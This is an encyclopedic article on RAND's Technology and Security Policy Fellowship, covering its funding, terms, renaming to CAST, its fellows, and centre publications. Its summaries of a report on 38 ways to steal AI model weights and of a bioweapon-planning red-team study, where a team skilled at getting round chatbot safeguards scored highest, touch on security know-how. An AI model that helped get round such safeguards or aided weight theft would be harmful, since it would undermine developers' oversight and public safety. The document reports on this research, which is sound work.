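# RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship

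## What the fellowship is, how it began and who paid for it

RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship is a paid research programme for people who study artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and other technologies that are relevant to national security. RAND, a large American policy research organization, runs it from one of its research centres and renamed it the Center on AI, Security, and Technology Fellowship in 2026. Fellows range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. They spend most of their time on their own research, with a RAND expert as mentor, and may spend up to a day a week on studies that RAND's clients commission.

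RAND is a nonprofit that dates from 1948. It began with almost unrestricted funding from the US Air Force and still works largely for government. In 2023 it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to Jordan Schneider's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, an interview with RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Most of its business is client-sponsored research, in which a government department or other body commissions and pays for a study. Matheny said that the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. RAND's researchers often object to the question, and he estimated that they persuade the sponsor to reframe it about a third of the time. The fellowship is partly an exception to this arrangement, because philanthropic gifts launched it and fellows choose most of their own questions.

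The fellowship's original name is easy to confuse with that of its first host, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), a research centre within RAND that had its own staff and donors. A gift to TASP may therefore not have funded the fellowship, and a TASP report may have been written by someone who was not a fellow.

### The work and the terms

Fellows do their research inside RAND, whereas several Washington fellowships place people in government. One of these, Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, has a very similar name. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced a first class of 15 people, who went to federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks to work on AI or biosecurity policy. RAND fellows have a mentor instead of a host office and are expected to produce research.

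An early listing for the job, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, is still on the opportunities board of the effective altruism movement. The movement tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. The listing offered "in-depth, independent research" on an area of technology and security policy, mentorship from RAND policy experts, and a chance to join client-sponsored research for an average of up to one day a week.

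Matheny gave Schneider the same division in percentages. About 80 per cent of the time was "open to the fellows to decide how to spend it", and the other 20 per cent, equivalent to one day in a five-day week, went on policy analysis for people in government, such as an assistant secretary of defense. Matheny spoke of this client work as part of the job, while the listing made it optional and set a maximum. The listing's wording is probably standard at RAND, because RAND describes another programme in almost the same words. Its *Stanton Fellows* do a year of independent research on nuclear security and may spend up to one day a week on client-sponsored work.

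That one day a week may be especially useful to a newcomer to policy, because the fellow spends it working with RAND staff on a question that an official has asked. Matheny described those teams as an internal labour market, in which researchers pick their projects and the person who leads one study may be a junior member of the next.

The first listing set the fellowship at one year, with the possibility of two more. A later version, also titled *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* and online in February 2026, gave a typical length of six months, with renewals up to the same three-year maximum. Both versions allowed full-time or part-time work and accepted candidates from undergraduate level to mid-career.

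The February listing offered US fellows a stipend of $40,000 to $200,000, plus support for health and dental insurance. It gave no figure for the UK, where pay depended on experience. *Students Can Earn Up to $40,000 Through Prestigious Policy Fellowship*, in the science students' newsletter That Black Chemist, gave the same range and described it as annual. If so, a six-month fellow at the bottom of the range would receive about $20,000. The headline presented the bottom of the range as the maximum, presumably because student readers could expect to start there.

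Applicants must also be able to obtain and keep a government security clearance, though they need not hold one when they apply. The listings open the programme to US citizens, UK citizens and people who have lived in the UK for at least twelve months, and applicants must have the right to work in the country where they will be based. Foreign researchers can therefore qualify through a year's residence in the UK, but apparently not through residence in the US, however long. RAND does not apply the clearance rule to everyone in the same centre. In its advert for a senior administrator there, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, RAND preferred but did not require the ability to get a US clearance.

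By May 2026 the board listed the programme under its new name, *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, with the same length, pay and clearance rules. The listing allowed remote work but gave San Francisco and Washington as the preferred RAND offices. Fellows were now to work in the host centre's "focus areas", whereas the first listing had allowed any area of technology and security policy. That would qualify Matheny's 80 per cent somewhat, since a fellow who chooses from the centre's agenda has less freedom than one who brings a question from outside it.

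Both 2026 listings carry a notice that AI generated the text, so small differences in wording deserve little weight. The February version mentions the weekly day of client work and the May version doesn't, but this may be the software's omission rather than a change by RAND. The figures for pay and length are more reliable because they match those in the newsletter.

### A start in 2023

Some accounts date the fellowship to 2022. The records point to 2023.

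Matheny became RAND's sixth president on July 5, 2022, as citybiz reported in *Jason Matheny Appointed CEO of RAND Corporation* (2022). He had just led White House policy on technology and national security, and was previously founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy also funded. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million. Matheny assigned the money "to launch two new initiatives", according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The initiatives were a technology policy training programme and a research fund.

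The page does not use the fellowship's eventual name, but its title mentions fellowships, and the timing fits. Shortly after completing his first year as president, Matheny told Schneider that RAND had "just recently" issued a call for applications to a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. RAND was then celebrating its 75th anniversary, which places the interview in the second half of 2023, so the call went out around the middle of that year or a little later.

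A 2022 start for the fellowship is hard to reconcile with a gift to launch one in spring 2023. The host centre's age also fits the later date. In its advert for the operations post, written after TASP merged with another centre in October 2025, RAND said both centres had started less than three years earlier, so neither can have started before autumn 2022. The earlier date may come from Open Philanthropy's own programme, which had an application round in 2022 for placements due to begin in 2023. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still has a page on that round.

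### The gifts and what they bought

Five more gifts from Open Philanthropy followed the first. Its grant pages and those of Good Ventures record these sums and uses:

| Award date | Amount | Uses named |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new centre for China studies |
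| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | "Multiple initiatives" |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new centre for China studies |
| **Total** | **$32 million** | |

The July 2024 entry combines two Open Philanthropy sources. The $5 million figure comes from its list of grants, and the month comes from its page on the TASP gift, which describes that gift as a successor to "our July 2024 support".

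All six were discretionary gifts to RAND, for its president to allocate. An older grant, by contrast, paid for a specific study. In 2014 Vermont's legislature wanted a report on the consequences of legalizing marijuana, and RAND asked for help with the cost. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the reasoning at length. The state had found $20,000, the lead researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. The funder knew the question, the lead researcher, the price and the deadline before it agreed, and it published its reservations, including that RAND's rates seemed fairly high.

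The later gifts were many times larger, and their public explanations are a paragraph or two long. For the first, Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's record in government and at Georgetown and said that Luke Muehlhauser, the head of its grantmaking on AI governance, had recommended the gift. It filed the money under its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The case rested on confidence in Matheny's judgement, as expected when he was to decide how to spend the money. Still, the page lists the two uses, which Matheny had settled by the time Open Philanthropy published it. There is no record of how far RAND and the funder had discussed them beforehand, which matters for the later dispute over the funder's influence at RAND.

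The fellowship received only part of the $32 million. Four of the gifts, those of April 2023, October 2023, April 2024 and May 2025, total $21 million and list the training programme alongside other uses. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, on the largest of them, says that Matheny allocated the money across "multiple initiatives, including" the four in the table, so there may have been others. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* uses the same wording for the May 2025 gift. None of the pages gives a split, so even where a gift had two listed uses, as in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, the fellowship might have received nine-tenths of the money or one-tenth.

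According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, Matheny allocated the $6 million of August 2024 to TASP, which hosted the fellowship but also employed researchers and published studies. Some of the money may have paid fellows. Stipends vary too much to calculate the fellowship's cost from the number of fellows. Before insurance and overheads, $1 million covers five years of a fellow's time at the top of the published range and 25 years at the bottom.

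Open Philanthropy's six gifts averaged about $15 million a year over the roughly two years in which they arrived, or some 4 per cent of RAND's revenue in 2023. They make up a much larger share of the money RAND can use to pay people to choose their own topics, because most of its revenue is tied to a client's question. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money, in absolute terms, as in its early years, and credited foundations and some ambitious work for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

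TASP had at least one donor besides Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, a page in a database that compiles grant records from other sources, lists about $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The grant was general support for the centre, and the entry does not mention fellows. Other AI funding at RAND has no visible link to the fellowship. RAND's *Canary* describes a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. The project's main support is a commitment from the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED.

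### From TASP to CAST

Jeff Alstott, TASP's founding director, still held the post in April 2025, when SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025) listed Alstott's earlier work in the intelligence agencies and at the White House. Like Matheny, RAND's president, Alstott had served at both the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, so fellows who joined TASP in its first two years worked under two leaders who had recently made technology policy in government.

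On October 1, 2025, TASP merged with RAND's Meselson Center to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND described TASP as studying how technologies with both civilian and military uses change global competition and threats. The Meselson Center had worked on biological threats, emerging technologies and the security of AI systems. CAST employed about 75 full-time staff, according to the advert for its operations post, which gave no figure for fellows.

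The directorship went to Sella Nevo, who had run the Meselson centre, according to edX's *Sella Nevo*. RAND's *Staff* now lists Nevo as CAST's founding director and does not include Alstott among the leaders. Nevo's background differs from Alstott's. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) describes Nevo as an expert in information security who had worked at Google, leading a team that used machine learning to forecast floods. In that interview, Nevo said CAST's role was to bring together technologists, the national security community and policymakers. A fellowship that takes in computer scientists and gives them a day a week with government clients would serve that purpose well, though Nevo did not mention it.

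CAST belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which Matan Chorev has directed since March 2026 (RAND, 2026). TASP and the Meselson Center were the division's first two centres. The merger gave fellows a wider choice of subjects. RAND lists focus areas for CAST that range from the computing power behind AI to the early detection of pandemics.

The fellowship was slower to adopt its host's new name. The February 2026 listing, four months after the merger, still used the old name, but the May listing used the new one. In August 2026, RAND's *Site Map* included a "Center on AI, Security, and Technology Fellowship" among RAND's educational opportunities.

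### Applications in late 2026, and the resident posts

It is unclear whether RAND is accepting new fellows at the end of 2026. When the programme carried TASP's name, the students' newsletter described applications as open all year. The site map shows that the fellowship still had an entry on RAND's website in August 2026. But RAND's *Educational Opportunities* page, where a student would probably look, omitted it in both July and November. That page covers a summer programme for graduate students, RAND's own graduate school, the Stanton fellowship and places for serving military officers. In October, CAST's own page advertised staff jobs and mentioned students at RAND's graduate school, but not the fellowship. RAND may have paused recruitment, or its web pages may be poorly maintained. Anyone who wants to apply may want to ask CAST before preparing an application.

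An applicant could easily mistake one of the staff jobs for the fellowship. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* advertised a post at CAST in Washington with a salary of $88,000 to $211,900, health, life and disability insurance, a savings plan and paid leave. Like a fellowship, a residency has an end date, and RAND advertised a 2026 version as a fixed-term job. The pay ranges for the residency and the fellowship also mostly overlap.

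A resident's work is different from a fellow's, though. Residents lead research that CAST needs, draft briefs and memos, follow AI law and policy in the United States and abroad, and help to produce analysis at short notice. The adverts include nothing like the four days a week that Matheny promised fellows for their own questions. Entry is also harder. Undergraduates could apply for the fellowship but didn't qualify for a residency. For the lowest grade, RAND's 2025 *AI Policy Research Resident* advert for TASP required a doctorate, or a master's degree and at least three years of relevant experience, with a further route for people whose highest degree was a bachelor's.

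## What fellows and their centre have published

Publications are the most visible product of the fellows' research, but author lists rarely show who was a fellow. RAND's reports tend to give an author's employer but not the type of post, so a six-month fellow and a permanent researcher may both be listed as "RAND". Only one of the works discussed here has an author note that identifies a fellow.

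RAND lists eight research areas for CAST. Four are about AI: the security of AI systems, the compute they need, the electricity they use, and technology policy and governance. Three are about biology: the overlap between AI and biotechnology, resilience to biological disasters, and "mirror life", a potential form of life made of mirror-image molecules that might endanger all other life. The eighth is building AI analysts that can do CAST's research "at machine speed and scale", which may change what the centre needs from junior fellows if it works.

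### Protecting model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes how a company could prevent the theft of its most advanced AI model. It focuses on weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because they contain most of what the developer paid for. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and restrictions on use.

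Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. An engineer can remember a model's design, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most staff who use a model don't need to be able to copy it.

The paper draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and people from national security agencies. It lists 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill. The experts helped score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each class of attacker against a technology company with ordinary defences.

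Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker. A defence first appears at the lowest level where the attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, which in practice means the method scored above 1 for them. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state-level attackers. A company worried about criminals but not foreign intelligence services could reasonably ignore those eight.

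| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; access controls; standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
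| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

The top two levels differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. Level 4 is meant to stop operations that a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year, and level 5 is meant to stop the handful it cares about most. At level 5, nobody may enter the secure area unsupervised, and the company must develop its hardware and software itself or buy them from an extremely reliable source. The report said that reaching this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

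The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on the low tens. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgement. The scheme is meant as a starting point, not a compliance standard, and it leaves open which level any given model needs.

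According to an author note, five of the six authors were at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The note lists no one as a fellow. Sella Nevo and Jeff Alstott were centre directors, while Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley could have been fellows or staff. RAND credits the work to the Meselson Center, which became part of the fellowship's present host only later, through a merger. Bradley later co-wrote *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* with Mitch, Malone and colleagues, a report on the policy side of the problem.

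When the report came out, AI companies had promised stronger security for more dangerous models but had not settled what that meant in practice. The levels gave them a shared vocabulary for describing that security. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for example, pairs thresholds for dangerous capabilities with RAND's security levels.

Building the defences has been slower. In 2024 the experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step was confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. The authors also recommended a dedicated, tamper-resistant device for handling weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the field's priorities. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, confidential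 computing fourth and the secure device eighth.

CAST's director, Nevo, was one of the two senior authors on that ranking. Several other authors were also at RAND, but again none is identified as a fellow. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and helped design the interviews and workshop. A specification for high-end security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose the conflict at length, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to check whether the method favoured the company. The outside experts' scores determined the order, which gives some protection against bias, but a ranking also depends on which options people discuss.

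### AI and biological attacks

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the results of a study that tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. A 2023 report described the work in progress. Members of Congress cited the study in a letter.

The researchers had teams play attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts then rated the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility.

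Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than those written with the internet alone, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. That figure is the average for two models, one whose teams scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and one whose teams scored 0.56 lower. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64 per cent of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the day "did not measurably change the risk".

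That does not show that the chatbots were harmless. With so few teams, one unusually able member could shift the average more than a chatbot would. An additional team with experience of getting round chatbots' safeguards scored highest. A single team can't show whether that experience was the cause, but its score is a reason not to rely on the average.

TASP does not appear to have run the study. RAND's catalogue record lists the Global and Emerging Risks division, which included TASP, and RAND's Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, but it doesn't mention TASP or the fellowship. People who cite the study as the fellowship's work are probably crediting the wrong part of RAND.

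The models are also long out of date. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test with newer models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI help, and found no significant difference in how many completed a core set of biology tasks. The two studies complement each other because the RAND teams wrote plans and Hong's participants did practical work. But novices' results are weak evidence of what trained biologists could do with the same help, and neither study tested the models of late 2026.

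CAST now operates Canary, a joint project with METR, as part of its work on AI and biotechnology. RAND describes Canary's work as risk evaluation of leading AI models and biosecurity research. A standing project could repeat tests as models improve, which matters because the models tested may be obsolete by the time a result is published.

### Checking how other countries use AI chips

The author note that does identify a fellow is in a paper from outside RAND's own series. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how features in computing hardware could help outsiders check what AI developers are doing. Three of its ten authors, including Gabriel Kulp, contributed equally. The note, from May 2025, lists Kulp as a current Technology and Security Policy Fellow and includes a disclaimer that the views are not RAND's.

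Kulp was also first author of a January 2024 RAND working paper on governance mechanisms built into chips. It may not have come out of the fellowship, because Kulp was a fellow in May 2025 but not necessarily when the paper was published.

Two months after the author note, Kulp was second author of a longer study from TASP, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It is about how rival governments could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Kulp was probably still a fellow, but this time the title page gives only "RAND" as Kulp's affiliation. It gives the same affiliation for Mauricio Baker, who wrote most of the text, and Lennart Heim, who managed the research. The other two authors came from the University of Bristol and a nonprofit that works on AI verification.

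The study covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A government might agree, for instance, not to deploy a powerful model widely until tests had shown that it wouldn't help people build weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the declared projects were what the government claimed, and that there were no undeclared projects in known or hidden data centres.

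Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle do both jobs:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

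Inspectors would use power readings from the sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre had done, and would rerun samples of the declared work on separate, trusted machines. If the readings implied 100 units of computing in a month and the declared projects explained only 85, the government would have to account for the other 15. It might try to hide them by declaring deliberately wasteful programs, so inspectors would also need a way to recognize those. The study lists this as one of the open problems.

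Having six sources should make cheating harder, because even if a government tampered with its chips, its engineers could still report it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods could give much more detail, but a determined government could probably evade them until there is substantial progress on the listed problems. If developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of scattered consumer devices, methods that watch AI chips would miss that training altogether.

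A more basic limitation is that inspectors can only check compliance with the rules governments write. Even if they proved that a model scored below some limit on a safety test, the model could still be dangerous if the test was poor. Inspection might also expose trade secrets or give too much power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting checks to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

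No client commissioned the work. TASP paid for it from operating income and gifts, and lists more donors than the grant records suggest. They are Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn and seven others, including Longview, Founders Pledge and the Waking Up Foundation. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

The study calls for more research funding, and some of TASP's donors were already active in the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn supported TASP, had granted $4.1 million for related hardware research in 2024, and Longview expected to add $2 million to $10 million. The overlap is not surprising because so few people work on the problem, and the study discloses both the grants and the donors.

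### How much power AI will need

TASP's forecast of AI's electricity demand is easier to test, because some of its dates are close. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, 2025) estimates how much power data centres would need if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially. According to RAND's newsletter *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), the paper projected that they would need 10 gigawatts of extra capacity in 2025 alone, and a total of 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 by 2030. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. The newsletter describes Konstantin Pilz and Heim as being from RAND but does not specify whether either was a fellow.

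*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives earlier figures for the same trend. The growth rates below come from dividing each figure by the previous one and spreading the increase evenly over the years between them.

| Year | Capacity for AI (gigawatts) | Implied growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.3 | |
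| 2025 | About 21 | 2.2 times |
| 2027 | 68 | 1.8 times |
| 2030 | 327 | 1.7 times |

In the forecast, growth therefore slows somewhat. If capacity doubled every year after 2027, it would reach 544 gigawatts by 2030, rather than 327. The lower figure is still about 3.7 times the 2022 capacity of all the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, which was 88 gigawatts according to the key findings reproduced in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

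So far the near-term part looks reasonable, and perhaps low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, compared with the 21 in the table. The true gap is probably smaller, because Epoch assumes that every chip runs at full power at once and counts chips that buyers may not have installed. From 30 gigawatts, capacity would have to grow by about 50 per cent a year to reach 68 by the end of 2027.

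The 2030 figure is much more doubtful. The International Energy Agency expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25 per cent a year, as TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* reports. The agency expects all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Capacity is always higher than average use, but if AI data centres had 327 gigawatts of capacity and used only half of it, they alone would draw about 163 gigawatts.

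Much of the disagreement comes from method. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim extended a trend in chip supply, so their forecast shows what the industry would want if nothing constrained it. But they also reported that a new grid connection took four to seven years in parts of the United States such as Virginia, so a data centre that joined the queue in 2025 might not have power before 2030. The forecast therefore works better as a measure of the coming shortage than as a prediction of what companies will build.

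The paper's estimate for single projects has more support. It put the largest training run of 2030 at up to 8 gigawatts, which is within the 4 to 16 that Epoch AI expects. The paper also warned that American companies short of power might build abroad, where their models could be easier to steal, a risk covered in the earlier work on weights.

RAND has since moved from estimating the size of the demand to studying the obstacles to meeting it. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), the third report in a series, compares U.S. sites that might have enough power by 2030. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) looks at shortages of electrical equipment. A policy brief, *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, recommends faster permits and grid connections, better use of existing power lines, and extra generation for emergencies.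 Energy is one of CAST's research areas, but that alone does not show that these reports came from CAST or the fellowship.

### Tracing the fellowship's part

These publications are good evidence of the subjects that fellows work near, and readers can judge their quality, but they are poor evidence of what the fellowship added. The study of international agreements comes closest to showing this because it describes each author's contribution. Kulp worked on the hardware analysis and helped to structure the report. However, the only reason to connect that contribution with the fellowship is a note in a different paper. Kulp is also among the people thanked for help with the report on model weights, which a list of publications by author would miss.

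A search of RAND's catalogue would also miss any work that fellows publish elsewhere in a personal capacity, as Kulp did, and the work for government clients that never becomes public. An official might value a short private memo more than a long report. Even a complete list would not show whether the same people would have written the same papers in another job.

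## Where fellows come from and where they go

There seems to be no public list of past or present fellows. RAND's staff page for CAST lists only the centre's leaders. This section therefore relies on short biographies that universities, think tanks and magazines post about their staff and contributors, which identify eight people as past or present fellows.

One of the eight now works in government, one has moved to another think tank, and three went on to other posts at RAND. The other three have no later job on record, and some of them may still be fellows. None of the eight appears to have joined an AI company.

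### The eight confirmed fellows

Ashley Lin is Strategic Coordinator at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Georgetown University's *Ashley Lin*. Lin became a fellow before finishing an undergraduate degree, but had already helped with research at the Special Competitive Studies Project, the military's Southern Command and the Georgetown centre that Matheny used to lead. As a fellow, Lin studied how well US export controls work and how a conflict over Taiwan would affect the supply of compute, according to The Wire China's *Ashley Lin*.

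Georgetown mentions Lin's research at RAND but not the fellowship. An earlier biography, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*, gives the title "Technology and Security Policy Fellow". Other former fellows in government may be hard to find if their current employers also shortened that title to "RAND".

Christian Chung spent more than a decade in US intelligence before starting a doctorate at Princeton. While still a doctoral student, Chung was a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and then at RAND, according to *Christian Chung* from CNAS, a Washington think tank on defence policy. Chung has not finished the doctorate and is now a visiting fellow at a different defence think tank, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Christian Chung*. Because Chung moved from one research post held alongside a degree to another, this case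 is weak evidence of what job the fellowship leads to.

The three fellows with later posts at RAND all have technical backgrounds. Kevin Wei has degrees in law, computer science, global affairs and mathematics, and had worked in the tech industry. RAND's *Kevin Wei* lists Wei as an adjunct technical analyst and dates the fellowship from 2023 to 2025, which would put Wei among the first fellows. It uses the word "fellow" without the full title, but Wei was at TASP and the dates fit.

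Gaurav Sett came to RAND with two computer science degrees and internships at the Federal Reserve Board and the *Washington Post*. Sett is now a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school and an assistant policy researcher, according to RAND's *Gaurav Sett*. IFP's *Gaurav Sett* also lists Sett as a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank.

It is less certain whether Patricia Paskov has left the fellowship for another job at RAND. Paskov built machine learning models at the publisher Condé Nast and ran large randomized trials with the World Bank before turning to AI model testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Patricia Paskov* gives the fellowship as Paskov's post at RAND, while RAND's *Patricia Paskov* calls Paskov a "researcher" who helped launch CAST's work on European AI policy. RAND's page is probably later, because it uses the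 name CAST. But RAND often doesn't distinguish fellows from staff, so "researcher" could be a new job or a looser description of the old one.

Of those with no later post on record, Matt Chessen is the most senior. He was a career diplomat and deputy science and technology adviser to the Secretary of State, and led the State Department's AI strategy. Lawfare's *Matt Chessen* describes him as a fellow who leads RAND initiatives on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), a far more senior role than a training post. Marianne Lu may be among the most junior, although Lawfare's *Marianne Lu* lists only the fellowship and a Stanford degree.

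Gabriel Kulp, the fellow who worked on verifying AI agreements, has since turned to protecting the most sensitive AI data centres. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in *Gabriel Kulp* that he was starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing equipment while studying for a doctorate in AI.

### RAND authors who may not have been fellows

Several people with more prominent careers wrote for RAND, but that doesn't show they were fellows. Bilva Chandra leads research on responsible development for some of Google DeepMind's models, and previously worked on product safety at OpenAI and led a team's work on synthetic media at the US AI Safety Institute, according to International Journalism Festival's *Bilva Chandra*. Chandra also wrote a policy paper for RAND, *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (2024). But RAND's page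 for the paper doesn't call Chandra a fellow, and the festival's biography doesn't mention RAND. If Chandra did hold the fellowship, Chandra would be the first fellow in the count to move to an AI company.

Yusuf Mahmood, who co-wrote RAND's forecast of AI's power needs with two others, is now director of AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank. He worked part-time at RAND during law school, according to AFPI's *Yusuf Mahmood*. The fellowship allows this, but so do some of RAND's staff jobs, so he may not have been a fellow.

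Two other authors from the same field look more like staff than fellows. Mauricio Baker's title is Technical AI Policy Research Scientist, according to MATS's *Mauricio Baker*, and TASP advertised a job with that title separately from the fellowship. Konstantin Pilz was a research assistant, according to Just Security's *Konstantin F. Pilz*. Either could have been a fellow at another time.

The Org, a website that collects staff profiles, lists two more fellows, Ashwin Acharya and Sihao Huang. The count leaves both out because the profiles are a weak source. Neither dates the fellowship, and Huang's lists a post at Schmidt Futures as a second current job. Acharya would be another fellow with earlier experience in the field, including jobs at IAPS and at the Georgetown centre where Lin worked.

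### How far eight people can be trusted

Fellows who went on to prominent jobs are easier to find, because a White House post or a think tank appointment usually comes with an online biography. Someone who left policy for an ordinary software job has little reason to mention six months at RAND. Fellows who write for the public are also overrepresented in the sample, because magazines and conferences print biographies of their authors.

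The larger problem is that nobody outside RAND knows how many fellows there have been. If there were 50, and only one of the eight whose paths are known is in government, the share who went into government could be anywhere from 2 to 86 per cent, depending on what the other 42 did. The eight cases show that certain paths exist, but not how common they are.

RAND presumably has better records of where its alumni go. In an advert for research scientists at TASP, it said that "our alumni have gone on to important roles" at the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, the Defense Department, Congress, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and other think tanks. It also said that some had founded their own technology initiatives.

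A second advert, for the centre's policy residents, has a slightly different list of employers. RAND added Anthropic and replaced the Commerce Department with two bodies that were part of it, the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

These are alumni of TASP, so they include former staff as well as fellows. RAND gives no names, numbers or dates. The second list names ten institutions, which ten people could account for, or fewer if some changed jobs. (Chandra alone has worked at three of them, though not necessarily after RAND.) The claim is quite believable, since people would be expected to leave a Washington centre of that kind for government and the AI companies, but it can't be used as a placement record for the fellowship.

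### What the fellowship might add to a career

A security clearance is the most concrete thing a fellow could take to a government job, because it can save the next employer a long wait. But the published terms require only that applicants be able to get one and don't say that RAND will sponsor it. A six-month fellow might also leave before an investigation finished. None of the eight biographies mentions a clearance obtained through RAND. Chung and Chessen probably didn't need RAND for their first clearance, because they had worked in intelligence and diplomacy, where clearances are routine.

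Fellows could meet officials through their weekly day of client work, for example by doing a good study for an assistant secretary's office. A RAND advert for policy residents also offered "access to extensive government and industry connections", though that was for a staff job. No case of a fellow meeting officials through client work is documented. The biographies don't describe any client work, which may be because such work is often private.

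There is more evidence that RAND's name helps fellows. Lawfare, The Wire China and the Foundation for American Innovation all introduced fellows by their RAND title, which made up nearly all of Lu's biography. The name helps editors and conference organizers decide whom to take seriously. It probably matters most to people with few other credentials, and less to a former adviser to the Secretary of State.

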